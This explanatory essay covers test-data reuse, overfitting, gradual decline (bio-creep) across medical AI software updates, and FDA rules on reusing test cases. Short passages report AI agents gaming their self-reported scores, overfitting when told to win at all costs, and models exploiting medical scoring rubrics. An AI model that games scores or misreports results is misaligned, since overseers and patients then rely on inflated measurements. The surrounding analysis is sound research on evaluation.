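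"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing models on newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and every model did worse than on the original test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ImageNet loss was equal to about five years of progress on that benchmark.

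Overfitting would explain such a drop, but it would also predict that the newest models fall furthest, because their designers had the most feedback to learn from. In fact, the better models fell less and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

By this formula, a model that scores 90% on the old test scores 79.4% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% on the old test scores 87.9%. A gain of five points on the old test therefore corresponds to a gain of about 8.5 points on the new one. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old test corresponds to 1.11 points on the new one.

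Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They checked this by building three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, varying only how often crowd workers must have selected an image for it to be included. The original images had an average selection rate of 71%.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection rate | Average change in accuracy |
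|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. Even the matched set may have been harder than it looked. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that ten or so votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection rate, and that matching on these noisy estimates can bias the new test set. For example, a confusing photograph can get a high selection rate by luck and be included as an easy one.

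The straight line doesn't completely rule out overfitting. A harder test spreads out models that were bunched near 100% on the easier one, which could hide a small loss from reuse. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern would look the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by a similar amount. Kaggle's random splits are better evidence here because the public and private test examples normally come from the same pool.

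In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 lost test images from MNIST, a handwritten-digit recognition benchmark that researchers had used for 25 years. They observed no overfitting, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019).

### Why similar models do less damage

Mania and colleagues suggest that tests stay useful for longer than expected because the models people build are so similar. Suppose a team compares two models on 10,000 examples, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, one model will be right and the other wrong on about 3,200 examples. Which model is right on each of these is like a coin toss. If the models are both right or both wrong on 95% of examples, they differ on only 500.

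If two equally good models agree on 95% of examples, picking the higher scorer inflates its measured accuracy by 0.09 percentage points on average, compared with 0.23 points if their mistakes are unrelated. Picking the best of a thousand equally good models inflates it by about 0.5 points if every pair agrees on 95% of examples, and by about 1.3 points if their mistakes are unrelated.

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed in this way on 62%. Models from an automated search on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5%, but they were so accurate that they would have agreed on about 94% even if their mistakes had been unrelated.

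On a test set of 50,000 images, standard statistics can guarantee the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, if the team fixes the list of models in advance. Accounting for similarity between the models raises the number of models to about a million, and a stronger assumption about their shared mistakes raises it to 100 million.

Those numbers cover few rounds of testing when developers react to results. Each pass or fail doubles the number of possible models, so 257,000 models cover only 17 rounds of feedback, a million cover 19, and 100 million cover 26. Similarity between models therefore can't by itself explain why ImageNet remained a useful test after years of tuning. Mania and colleagues see it as one of several causes, along with researchers' habit of reacting only to clear improvements.

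Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found evidence for another cause, the simplicity of successful recipes. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, over up to several hundred rounds per task. The agents saw only their scores on a validation set of at least 5,000 examples, or five million tokens (short pieces of text) in the language task. On all eight tasks, these scores stayed close to scores on a separate holdout set.

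The researchers then summarised each improved recipe in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent with no access to the validation set. The second agent matched the first to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. A recipe that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set. The agents did just as well when the researchers told them only whether each model beat their previous best. They did overfit badly when the researchers told them to win at all costs and let them read the validation examples, which leaked the test itself.

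### Tuning directly on the test set

Most studies of test reuse have to infer how much developers tuned their models. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did the tuning themselves. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how fast a model learns) in each run. They then compared the combination that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data.

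| Benchmark | Examples available for training and testing | Inflation from tuning on the test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 points |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 points |
| RTE (logical inference) | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 points |

Tuning every model on the test set barely changed the rankings and did not change the winner on any of the five benchmarks. But when the researchers tuned only one model at a time this way, 18 of 40 models overtook a rival they should have trailed.

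Random search is a mild form of reuse, because it chooses each setting without using earlier results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites earlier work in which a search method that learns from its previous results overfit more than random search, sometimes even with larger validation sets. The paper also reanalyses seven large collections of tuning runs. Among runs where tuning found a real improvement at some point, about 60% showed no loss from overfitting, but about 10% ended with a worse setting than the one they started with.

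Results for automated AI research are mixed. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments with agents on Kaggle-style tasks in which choosing the final entry by test score rather than validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to reuse of the validation set and to agents gaming their self-reported scores. The gap is probably larger than the damage from these causes, because choosing by test score also favors entries that were lucky on the test.

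*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a reused benchmark. Even with 10,000 test items, one of the methods it compares adopted 71 changes that only appeared to help. Keeping the best of several candidates also let in such changes, but its final real improvement matched that of a method designed to prevent them. A research project can tolerate some bad changes if it improves overall, but in continuous deployment each one reaches users.

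### From leaderboards to release decisions

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting test reuse makes machine learning more reliable, and suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. They are probably right for a team that has that many examples, judges its models by average accuracy and doesn't try to game the test. For such a team, ease.ml/ci would require a lot of labeling to guard against a small error, but many release pipelines don't meet those conditions.

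A leaderboard only has to rank models correctly, and the ranking doesn't change if every score is too high by the same amount. A release rule, however, usually compares one score with a fixed threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 89% will pass a 90% threshold that it should fail if tuning on the test adds 1.5 points to its score. Comparing the new version with the old one helps only if the team has tuned both on the test to a similar degree.

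Replacing the test set risks changing its difficulty. The best ImageNet model would have passed an 80% threshold on the old images but missed it by almost eight points on the new ones, mostly because the new images were harder. A team that collects fresh data should therefore also run the previous version of its model on those data.

Small test sets are common where each item is expensive to write. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a weakness that allows severe overfitting when the sample is small, so it isn't a complete solution here.

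Even a large test set contains few examples of a rare failure. If a dangerous error affects one case in a thousand, a test of 10,000 examples contains about ten instances of it. A team that keeps changing its system until those ten pass may have fixed little beyond them. The test no longer detects the error, yet measured accuracy rises by only 0.1 percentage points, far too little to stand out in the Kaggle averages.

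Reacting only to clear improvements gives less protection when a test has many separate scores, because a model can set a record on some combination of them much more often. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the test size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there are a few fixed criteria, but with the square root of that number when there are many. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

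They also attacked four language-model benchmarks without seeing the answers to the questions. They submitted thousands of random mixtures of two models and combined the ones that looked good. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the final mixture falsely came first in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for every mixture that no earlier submission had beaten on every task.

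These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. But a CI report that breaks accuracy down by task or customer group gives developers this more detailed feedback after every commit. The good record of single-score leaderboards is therefore weak evidence that such a pipeline is safe.

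## Medical software updates: passing each test while getting worse

Medical software can get worse even if every update passes a properly run test on fresh data. This happens when each new version only has to be nearly as good as the last one, because the small losses add up. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. Scans and records labelled by experts are expensive, which gives makers of medical software a strong reason to reuse test data, so they may also face overfitting. The biostatistician Jean Feng has worked with several groups on approval rules that guard against both problems.

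### Ten small losses

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Before it went on sale in the United States, it flagged 87% of the patients who had a blockage (its sensitivity) and cleared 89% of those who didn't (its specificity).

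Suppose the maker of a similar program releases ten updates, and each is allowed to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it. Some allowance is reasonable, because an update may be faster or need fewer measurements, and no finite test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. Statisticians call a test with such an allowance a non-inferiority test, and they call the allowance its margin. But if every update loses the full point, sensitivity falls from 87% to 77%. Out of 1,000 patients with a blockage, the program then misses 230 instead of 130, although no single update added more than ten.

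More data makes this worse. Suppose each update's true loss is half a point, and the old and new versions disagree on 5% of the patients with a blockage. With 3,000 patients with a blockage, a test at the usual 5% error rate will confirm that the loss is under one point only about a third of the time. With 30,000, it will do so 99% of the time, so nearly every update with this small a loss passes. The test is working correctly, because each loss is within the one-point margin.

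Drugs can get worse while passing every trial if each new drug only has to be not much worse than an existing one and then becomes the standard for the next. Feng and colleagues think the risk is higher for software because companies can change it quickly and easily, and developers see the earlier results. They also mention that drug companies have sometimes changed a product to extend a patent or to make it harder for competitors to compare theirs with it.

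### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for deciding which updates to deploy. In most of them, a version is an acceptable replacement for another if it is better on sensitivity or specificity and no more than five points worse on the other measure.

- "Fixed" keeps the first version for ever.
- "Blind" approves every update.
- "Baseline" tests each update against the first version.
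- "Reset" tests each update against the version now in use.
- "BAC" (bad approval count) tests each update against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- "BABR" (bad approval and benchmark ratios) does the same, but allows more bad approvals if the product has also made proven improvements.

BAC and BABR compare an update with the approved versions in order, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first comparison it fails. This procedure, called gate-keeping, avoids the usual need to make each test stricter when running several. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is no higher than the error rate of a single test.

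The two policies also use alpha-investing, which treats alpha, the chance that a test wrongly approves something, as a budget that each test draws on. Under BAC, the simulated company was allowed 0.2 expected bad approvals in any stretch of about 15 time points. Each test used up an amount equal to its error rate, and the company got that amount back once the test was more than about 15 time points old. If the company proposed one update at every time point, it could give each test an error rate of about 1.3%, compared with the usual 5%.

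Under BABR, the company can also earn allowance by proving that a version is strictly better than the current benchmark, which is the last version that earned allowance. Switching back and forth between two equally good versions earns no allowance.

If used allowance were never restored, it would eventually run out and hardly any update could pass. But restoring it means the limit applies to each stretch separately, so BAC permits up to two bad approvals on average over ten successive stretches.

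### What happened in the simulations

In one simulation, the developers made 200 proposals that gradually got worse. Each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The developers alternated which measure they lowered, so every two proposals lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, 100 proposals improved for the first 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

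| Policy | Versions approved, steady decline | Final sensitivity | Versions approved, ups and downs | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 78.8% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Blind | all | no better than chance | 99 | 71.1% |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| BAC | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

The counts are averages over 50 runs and include the first version. During the steady decline, the company approved about nine updates under Reset, while sensitivity fell by about seven points and specificity by nearly as much. The company tested each update on newly collected data, so overfitting to an old test set did not cause the decline.

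Baseline prevented most of that loss, but did badly when the proposals went up and down in quality. By then the product had improved by about ten points, so an update could be much worse than the version in use and still beat the original version.

Reset did slightly better than BAC and BABR in that simulation. It is dangerous mainly when the proposals keep getting slightly worse, and Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to make that happen. A company that kept removing inputs to make its product cheaper might produce a similar series of proposals, but I don't expect most development to look like this.

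Controlling errors also delays improvements. In a third simulation, the developers retrained their model on a growing pool of data, so most updates helped. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, but some took longer to get there, which left early patients with a worse product than the company could have given them. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 92.2% under Blind, 84.0% under Reset and 82.5% under BAC.

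The evidence for bio-creep in medical AI comes from simulations like these, partly because bio-creep builds up over repeated updates and companies have rarely updated their products. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of AI devices cleared for sale in the United States reported an update with new data. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 review, found that real updates to clinical prediction models had mostly been one-off and ad hoc.

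Some newer update plans include a fixed point of comparison. *AEGIS*, a system for overseeing medical AI after release, put a model that outlines regions on tumour patients' scans through 12 rounds of updates. Each version had to score above 0.676 on an unchanging "Golden Dataset". That threshold was 0.05 below a fixed reference score, so the measured loss can't exceed 0.05 however many updates there are. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, had to meet the original product's targets for sensitivity and specificity. It also had to be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. The first requirement limits creep, and the second makes it harder to miss a loss for one group when the average is good.

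### Reusing a small test set

A fixed reference doesn't help much if the measurements are wrong, and a dataset used to test 12 versions in a row can produce inflated scores. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a research programme on this problem. Its *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that companies want to reuse their test data because good medical datasets are hard to collect, and that the agency needs ways to let them do so safely.

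One of the programme's main studies is by Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers trained five common types of model through 30 rounds of changes. In each round they tested the candidate models on the same fairly small dataset and kept the one with the highest AUC.

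The measured AUC rose well above the true value for the wider population. This inflation shrank when the researchers put Thresholdout, a noise-adding program by Dwork and colleagues, between the developer and the test data, but the reported scores also became less certain. *ThresholdoutAUC*, the code page of DIDSR, the FDA division behind the study, describes the added uncertainty as "mild" under the conditions of the experiments, which included detecting bleeding in the brain on CT scans.

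Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) are less optimistic in a later paper, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They write that methods of this kind need either far more test data than many fields can supply or very large amounts of noise. Gossmann and three other FDA researchers are among the paper's authors. Its alternative adds no noise, and developers learn only whether each update has passed.

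### The tree of possible updates

As in ease.ml/ci, pass/fail feedback doubles the number of possible updates at every step. A plan for 15 updates therefore has 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, possible tests, though the company will run only 15 of them.

The Bonferroni correction, which ease.ml/ci also uses, divides the allowed error equally among all the possible tests. If the company accepts a 10% chance of ever approving a bad update, each of the 32,767 tests gets an error rate of about one in 330,000. An update then passes only if its measured improvement is at least about 4.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so many good updates will fail. A single test with a 10% error rate would require only 1.3 times the standard error.

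The Bonferroni correction is wasteful here because it reserves nearly all of the error allowance for tests that the company never runs, and because it treats the updates as unrelated when most are slight variations on one model.

Alpha-recycling deals with the first problem. When an update passes, its share of the allowance moves to later tests. This is safe because the aim is to limit the chance of making even one mistake. If the update was good, approving it was not a mistake, so its allowance is still available. If it was bad, the company has already made a mistake, and later ones don't change whether it has made at least one.

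For a plan with three updates, seven possible tests and a 10% allowance, Bonferroni gives each test 1.4%. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues moved 80% of an approved update's share to the next test, and 80% of whatever remained to each later test until the next approval. Under this rule, if the first update passes, the second test gets its own 1.4% plus 1.1% from the first, about 2.6% in total because both parts are rounded down. If the second update also passes, the third test gets about 3.5%.

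The company can also divide the allowance unequally from the start, giving more to the tests it expects to run. If it is sure that every update will pass, it can put the full 10% on the first test and carry all of it over to the next test after each approval. Every test then has a 10% error rate, but after one failure nothing is left and no later update can pass.

A second version of the method also makes the correction smaller when several similar updates fail in a row, because reusing a test on similar models reduces its reliability less than reusing it on dissimilar ones.

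In the third version, the company writes an update plan in advance. The plan must specify exactly how each model will be produced, including the stream of data, the number of training examples and how settings are chosen. The company may depart from the plan. The planned models serve only as reference points in the calculation, so nobody approves them for use and the developers never see their results.

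This helps because an actual update that stays close to the plan makes nearly the same predictions as the planned one. If the planned model scores too high on the test data by chance, the actual one probably does too, by a similar amount. The method uses part of the allowance to limit the error for the planned models, so the actual updates need a smaller correction. A company that follows its plan exactly needs a correction for roughly 15 tests instead of 32,767.

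### A bad developer, a good developer and intensive-care patients

Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tries to overfit to a test set of only 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, each giving weight to a variable unrelated to the outcome. Whenever a change passed, the developer moved that variable's weight further in the same direction.

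When the company tested each change at a 10% error rate, it approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. Fifty unrelated tests at that rate could have produced a mistake in more than 99% of runs, but these tests all used the same cases and compared similar models. By the end, the company would have concluded that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. Bonferroni and all three versions of the new method kept the chance of approving an inferior model to the intended 10%.

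In the second simulation, a well-meaning developer retrained the model as data arrived and submitted it only when it had a good chance of passing. The simulation allowed up to 15 tests on 800 cases. On average, the company approved 2 updates under Bonferroni, 4.5 with recycling alone, 5 with the adjustment for similarity and 5.5 with a plan written in advance. The final AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 under Bonferroni. Most of the additional approvals came from recycling, which is also the simplest of the three methods and does not require a detailed plan.

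The researchers then used real intensive care records. The model predicted, 30 minutes ahead, whether a patient's average blood pressure would fall below 65 mmHg for five minutes. They trained the first version on 40 admissions, added one admission at a time, and tested 15 updates on 500 others. To pass, an update had to improve AUC, and its average predicted risk had to be within five percentage points of the actual rate.

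The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then slowed down. A model trained on 40 patients is easy to improve, so even a strict test will detect the early gains. The advantage may be larger for a mature product, where each gain is small, but the experiment doesn't show that.

In all three experiments, the required improvement over the original model rose by 0.01 AUC after each approval. This limits bio-creep but doesn't rule out every decline. If the requirement is 0.02, a version that is really 0.03 better than the original could still replace one that is really 0.06 better.

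Companies may dislike getting so little information. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want more detailed results, such as confidence intervals, and leave this to future work.

### When the patients change

All of these guarantees assume that the patients stay much the same. Hospitals buy new scanners, doctors change their treatments, and a model that was better last year may be worse now. In their 2019 paper, Feng and colleagues simulated models whose performance rose and fell in opposite cycles, so that a model that was worse on average sometimes looked better. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a company that had never updated. Part of that gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, but BAC's average over the whole period was also lower, at 68.7% against 71.2%.

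Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed learning the approval policy from experience. The method runs several policies side by side, ranging from blind approval to extreme caution, and gives more weight to those whose models have recently made fewer errors. It can also decline to make a prediction for a patient, which counts as a fixed loss. If labelled data keep arriving and the population doesn't change too suddenly, the company can set the method so that the expected average loss stays below this fixed loss plus a chosen margin.

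Feng tried this in four simulated settings, two with a changing population and two with a stable one. Repeated testing did well in the stable settings but badly when the population shifted after each approval. A cautious policy designed for hostile conditions had the opposite results. The learning method, which chose among 12 policies, matched or beat the best of the four fixed policies in every setting.

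The learning method helped less on real hospital data. Feng used ten years of intensive-care records to simulate a developer who retrained a model every quarter to predict deaths in hospital. The original model's average loss, a measure of its errors, rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. The learning method and repeated testing both kept the loss at around 0.08, but blind approval did slightly better than either safeguard, at 0.075. Feng considers blind approval too risky to use in practice. This is fair, because nobody could have known beforehand that the changes would be so gradual.

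The method also needs the correct answer for every patient in each new batch of monitoring data. A hospital soon knows whether a patient died there, but for a blood test that predicts cancer, it may take years to learn whether the prediction was right. In the meantime, doctors who see the prediction may treat the patient differently.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA tried a more limited update, which leaves the underlying model unchanged and adjusts its predictions as data come in. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* reports that their two procedures guarantee predictions non-inferior to the original model's. Because the comparison is always with the original, small losses can't build up without limit. Both procedures did better than the unchanged model at predicting the risk of a chronic lung disease.

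If the test data change along with the patients, a different score may come from the data and not the model, as with the new ImageNet photographs. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes three measures that separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new data. Retention is how well the model still performs on earlier patients, with less weight given to older data because some of those patients may no longer resemble the people the product serves.

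### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers propose ways to make fewer mistakes with the data a company already has. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examines how often an update that looks better on validation data is no better, or worse, on held-out data. Across 12 clinical prediction tasks, 20.0% of the updates accepted by the obvious rule of taking any validation improvement did not improve results on the held-out data.

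BRIDGE splits the labelled data into three parts, chooses the best candidate using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. None of the updates it accepted on the clinical tasks were false improvements. Across all the study's datasets, 38% to 64% of accepted changes with an apparent gain of half a point or less were false, compared with at most 4% of those with a gain above two points. A company could therefore avoid many bad updates by ignoring small gains. However, BRIDGE evaluates one update at a time, and its statistical guarantee covers the average over many tasks, not the lifetime of one product.

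*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) does offer a lifetime guarantee for AI systems that analyse studies, for example to decide whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active ingredient as the original. The error to avoid is declaring two drugs equivalent when they aren't. Before each update goes live, a program simulates new studies of drugs that are not equivalent and counts how often the updated system makes this error.

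The researchers divide a total error allowance of 0.5% so that it never runs out, however many updates there are. Apart from a small reserve, the first update gets 61% of the allowance, the second 15%, the third 7%, and so on, with each share proportional to one over the square of the update's number. Later updates face stricter tests and so need more simulated studies, but the number of studies grows slowly.

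An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposed ten rounds of changes in each of 20 runs. Without checks, the rate of false declarations reached 9.8%, against a target of 5%. With checks, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the system kept 82% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. The checks work because simulated drug studies are very easy to generate and the right answer is known in advance. Realistic brain scans of new patients are harder to generate. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of study that the program simulates.

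Clinical trials are expensive, so *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing results from an earlier trial when a company updates its model, by grouping patients according to whether the old and new models agree. This resembles active labelling in ease.ml/ci, but its conditions are harder to meet. The models must have the same purpose and use similar measurements, doctors must follow their advice to a similar degree in both trials, and patients with the same prediction must get the same treatment. The earlier results no longer apply if, for example, doctors trust the new version more than the old one.

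Some developers now use a language model as a judge to score medical AI systems, then use its scores to train or select updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues that such an update needs a separate clinical evaluation before it reaches patients. The article cites measurements of models that learned to exploit medical scoring rubrics, and evidence that judges from different model families share some of their errors, so a second judge may not catch the problem. It acknowledges that the evidence is new and that several of these claims rest mainly on preprints.

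## The US FDA's rules on reusing test data

In July 2012, three years before the papers on Thresholdout and the Ladder came out, the FDA published guidance on computer-assisted detection devices, which are programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan for a doctor to check. In the guidance, the agency discourages companies from testing one version after another on the same cases, and recommends precautions for those that do. It reissued the guidance with minor changes in September 2022.

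The guidance covers programs for CT scans of the colon, CT scans of the lungs, and chest X-rays. It doesn't apply to programs that diagnose a disease or that, like ContaCT, alert a specialist to urgent cases.

### Five controls

If a company changes a detection program in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it has to show the FDA that the new version is as safe and effective as a product already on sale. Retraining on different data can count as such a change. The evidence should include a test of the program without a doctor, on cases that its developers haven't used.

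The FDA prefers new cases for each version because of the risk of tuning. A company that wants to reuse cases should show that reuse doesn't bias the results unreasonably. The FDA recommends five controls.

The company should draw each test set at random from a larger database that grows over time. Developers then can't easily predict which cases the next test will contain, and successive tests overlap less. Two random sets of 800 cases share 320 on average if the database holds 2,000 cases, but only 80 if it holds 8,000.

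Cases from outdated scanners or imaging methods should leave the database. This protects against ageing, which a count of uses misses.

The company should also set a small, fixed limit on how many times it uses each case, so that it can't keep tuning its product to the same cases. The FDA doesn't specify a number. A company that used each case at most three times and needed 800 diseased cases per test would have to add about 267 new ones per test on average. Unlike the budget in ease.ml/ci, this limit has no calculated error rate, and the guidance doesn't pair it with a statistical correction like those of Feng and colleagues.

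A firewall should separate the developers from the team that runs the regulatory tests. Only that team sees the cases, and everyone else gets summary results. Without a firewall, a developer who learned that the program had missed eleven small nodules near the heart could fix those eleven and little else. The FDA compares this to clinical trials, where the people who propose changes to a trial don't see its interim results. Summary results still reveal some information, and a sensitivity figure reveals more than a pass or fail. Developers who see that figure after every test can tune the program to it, though more slowly than if they saw the cases.

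The last control is a log of who used the data each time, under what conditions and with what results. The company's records should include results it never reported to the FDA. Otherwise the company could test 20 versions and submit the best one as if it had tested no others. The records should also show that the company finished the program before testing it, and that no training cases got into the test set. Because the company keeps these records itself, they protect better against carelessness than against fraud.

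### Comparing old and new cases

A company that reuses test data should also report results separately for cases it has used before and for new cases. A program tuned to the old cases will probably do worse on the new ones.

Suppose a company tests an updated program on 800 patients with the disease, and 600 of them were in earlier tests.

| Diseased cases | Number | Found by the program | Sensitivity |
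|---|---|---|---|
| Reused | 600 | 558 | 93% |
| New | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| All | 800 | 734 | 92% |

If the company had promised a sensitivity of at least 90%, the program would pass on all the cases together and fail on the new ones alone. But the gap of five points could be partly luck. Its standard error is

√(0.93 × 0.07/600 + 0.88 × 0.12/200) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to ten points. The program might have lost nothing to tuning, or its score on the old cases might be badly inflated.

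Samples of this size would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time if the true gap were five points, and about a quarter of the time if it were three. To detect a five-point gap four times out of five, the company would need about 500 new diseased cases instead of 200, and it would then have less reason to reuse the old ones.

The FDA acknowledges that results for the separate groups will be less certain, but considers the direction of the difference helpful. It does not specify how large a difference would count against a product.

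The new cases might also be harder, like the new ImageNet photographs. The company could check this by running its first version on both groups, since nobody had tuned that version to either. If the first version also does five points worse on the new cases, tuning is probably not the reason for the drop.

### Plans for future updates

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA's approval system is designed for devices that stay largely unchanged once they are on sale, so changes generally require another submission. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A company applying to sell a device describes the updates it intends to make and how it will test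 them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI products. The FDA reissued it under the same title in August 2025. In the 2024 version, the FDA asks for a list of changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

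One of its hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original version's. If the new model passes the agreed tests, the company can release it. If the company then discovers that the model can also predict instability before it starts, and wants to advertise this, it needs a new submission because the plan included no tests of prediction.

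Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals, and the company shouldn't use them for development. If a company plans to use test data several times, the FDA asks how it will prevent bias from developers learning too much about the data and the results. The company proposes its own measures, and the FDA judges them when it reviews the plan. This is looser than the five controls for detection devices, even though the risk of tuning is probably greater because a plan allows more updates with less outside review.

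The advice is stronger on gradual decline. The company should compare each update with both the original product and the last modified version, which limits bio-creep. A company can win clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a rival's. If the rival has a plan, the law requires the comparison to use the rival's version from before any planned updates, so small losses from those updates can't lower the standard for the next company's product.

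If an update fails its tests, the company should record the failure and not release the update. However, it may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) lists this exception among the changes from the 2023 draft. The exception is reasonable when, for example, a damaged file caused the failure, but a lax investigation could let a company keep testing until it gets a pass.

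The makers of Fibresolve, the lung-disease program, used such a plan for their update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, they kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Two scans of one patient can look very similar, so a model trained on the first will do better on the second than it would on a new patient's scan.

### Few plans, few updates

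Most companies don't use these plans. Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues counted 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had one. Of those plans, 83% included a protocol for making and testing changes, and 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

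Updates were rare before the plans were introduced. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, examined FDA approvals for 416 AI devices up to July 2023 and found that 101 had been updated at least once, typically 17 months after the previous approval. Retraining on new data was reported for only six, while 55 gained a new prediction task. The count excludes changes too small to need approval and would also miss any update made under a plan.

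A company that releases an update only every 17 months can still have the problems of continuous deployment, because it can test dozens of candidates between two approvals. A reviewer therefore learns more about tuning from the log of unreported results than from the number of released versions.

Wu and colleagues also showed why a company shouldn't rely only on its newest test cases. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital, then retrained them on 5,000 X-rays from another. AUC rose by an average of 0.075 at the second hospital but fell by 0.176 at the first. Such an update would have passed a test that used only the second hospital's cases, despite making the program much worse for the first. Companies therefore need to keep older cases that still represent current patients, even though developers have had the most time to tune to them.

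### The price of new cases

Collecting new test cases takes a lot of work, mainly because most patients don't have the disease. If one scan in 100 shows it, a company that collects scans in the order they arrive needs 20,000 of them to find 200 diseased cases. Experts then have to mark where each abnormality is. The FDA lets companies add diseased cases to save effort, but warns that the results may not apply to ordinary patients. It also doesn't let them choose cases based on how well the program did on them.

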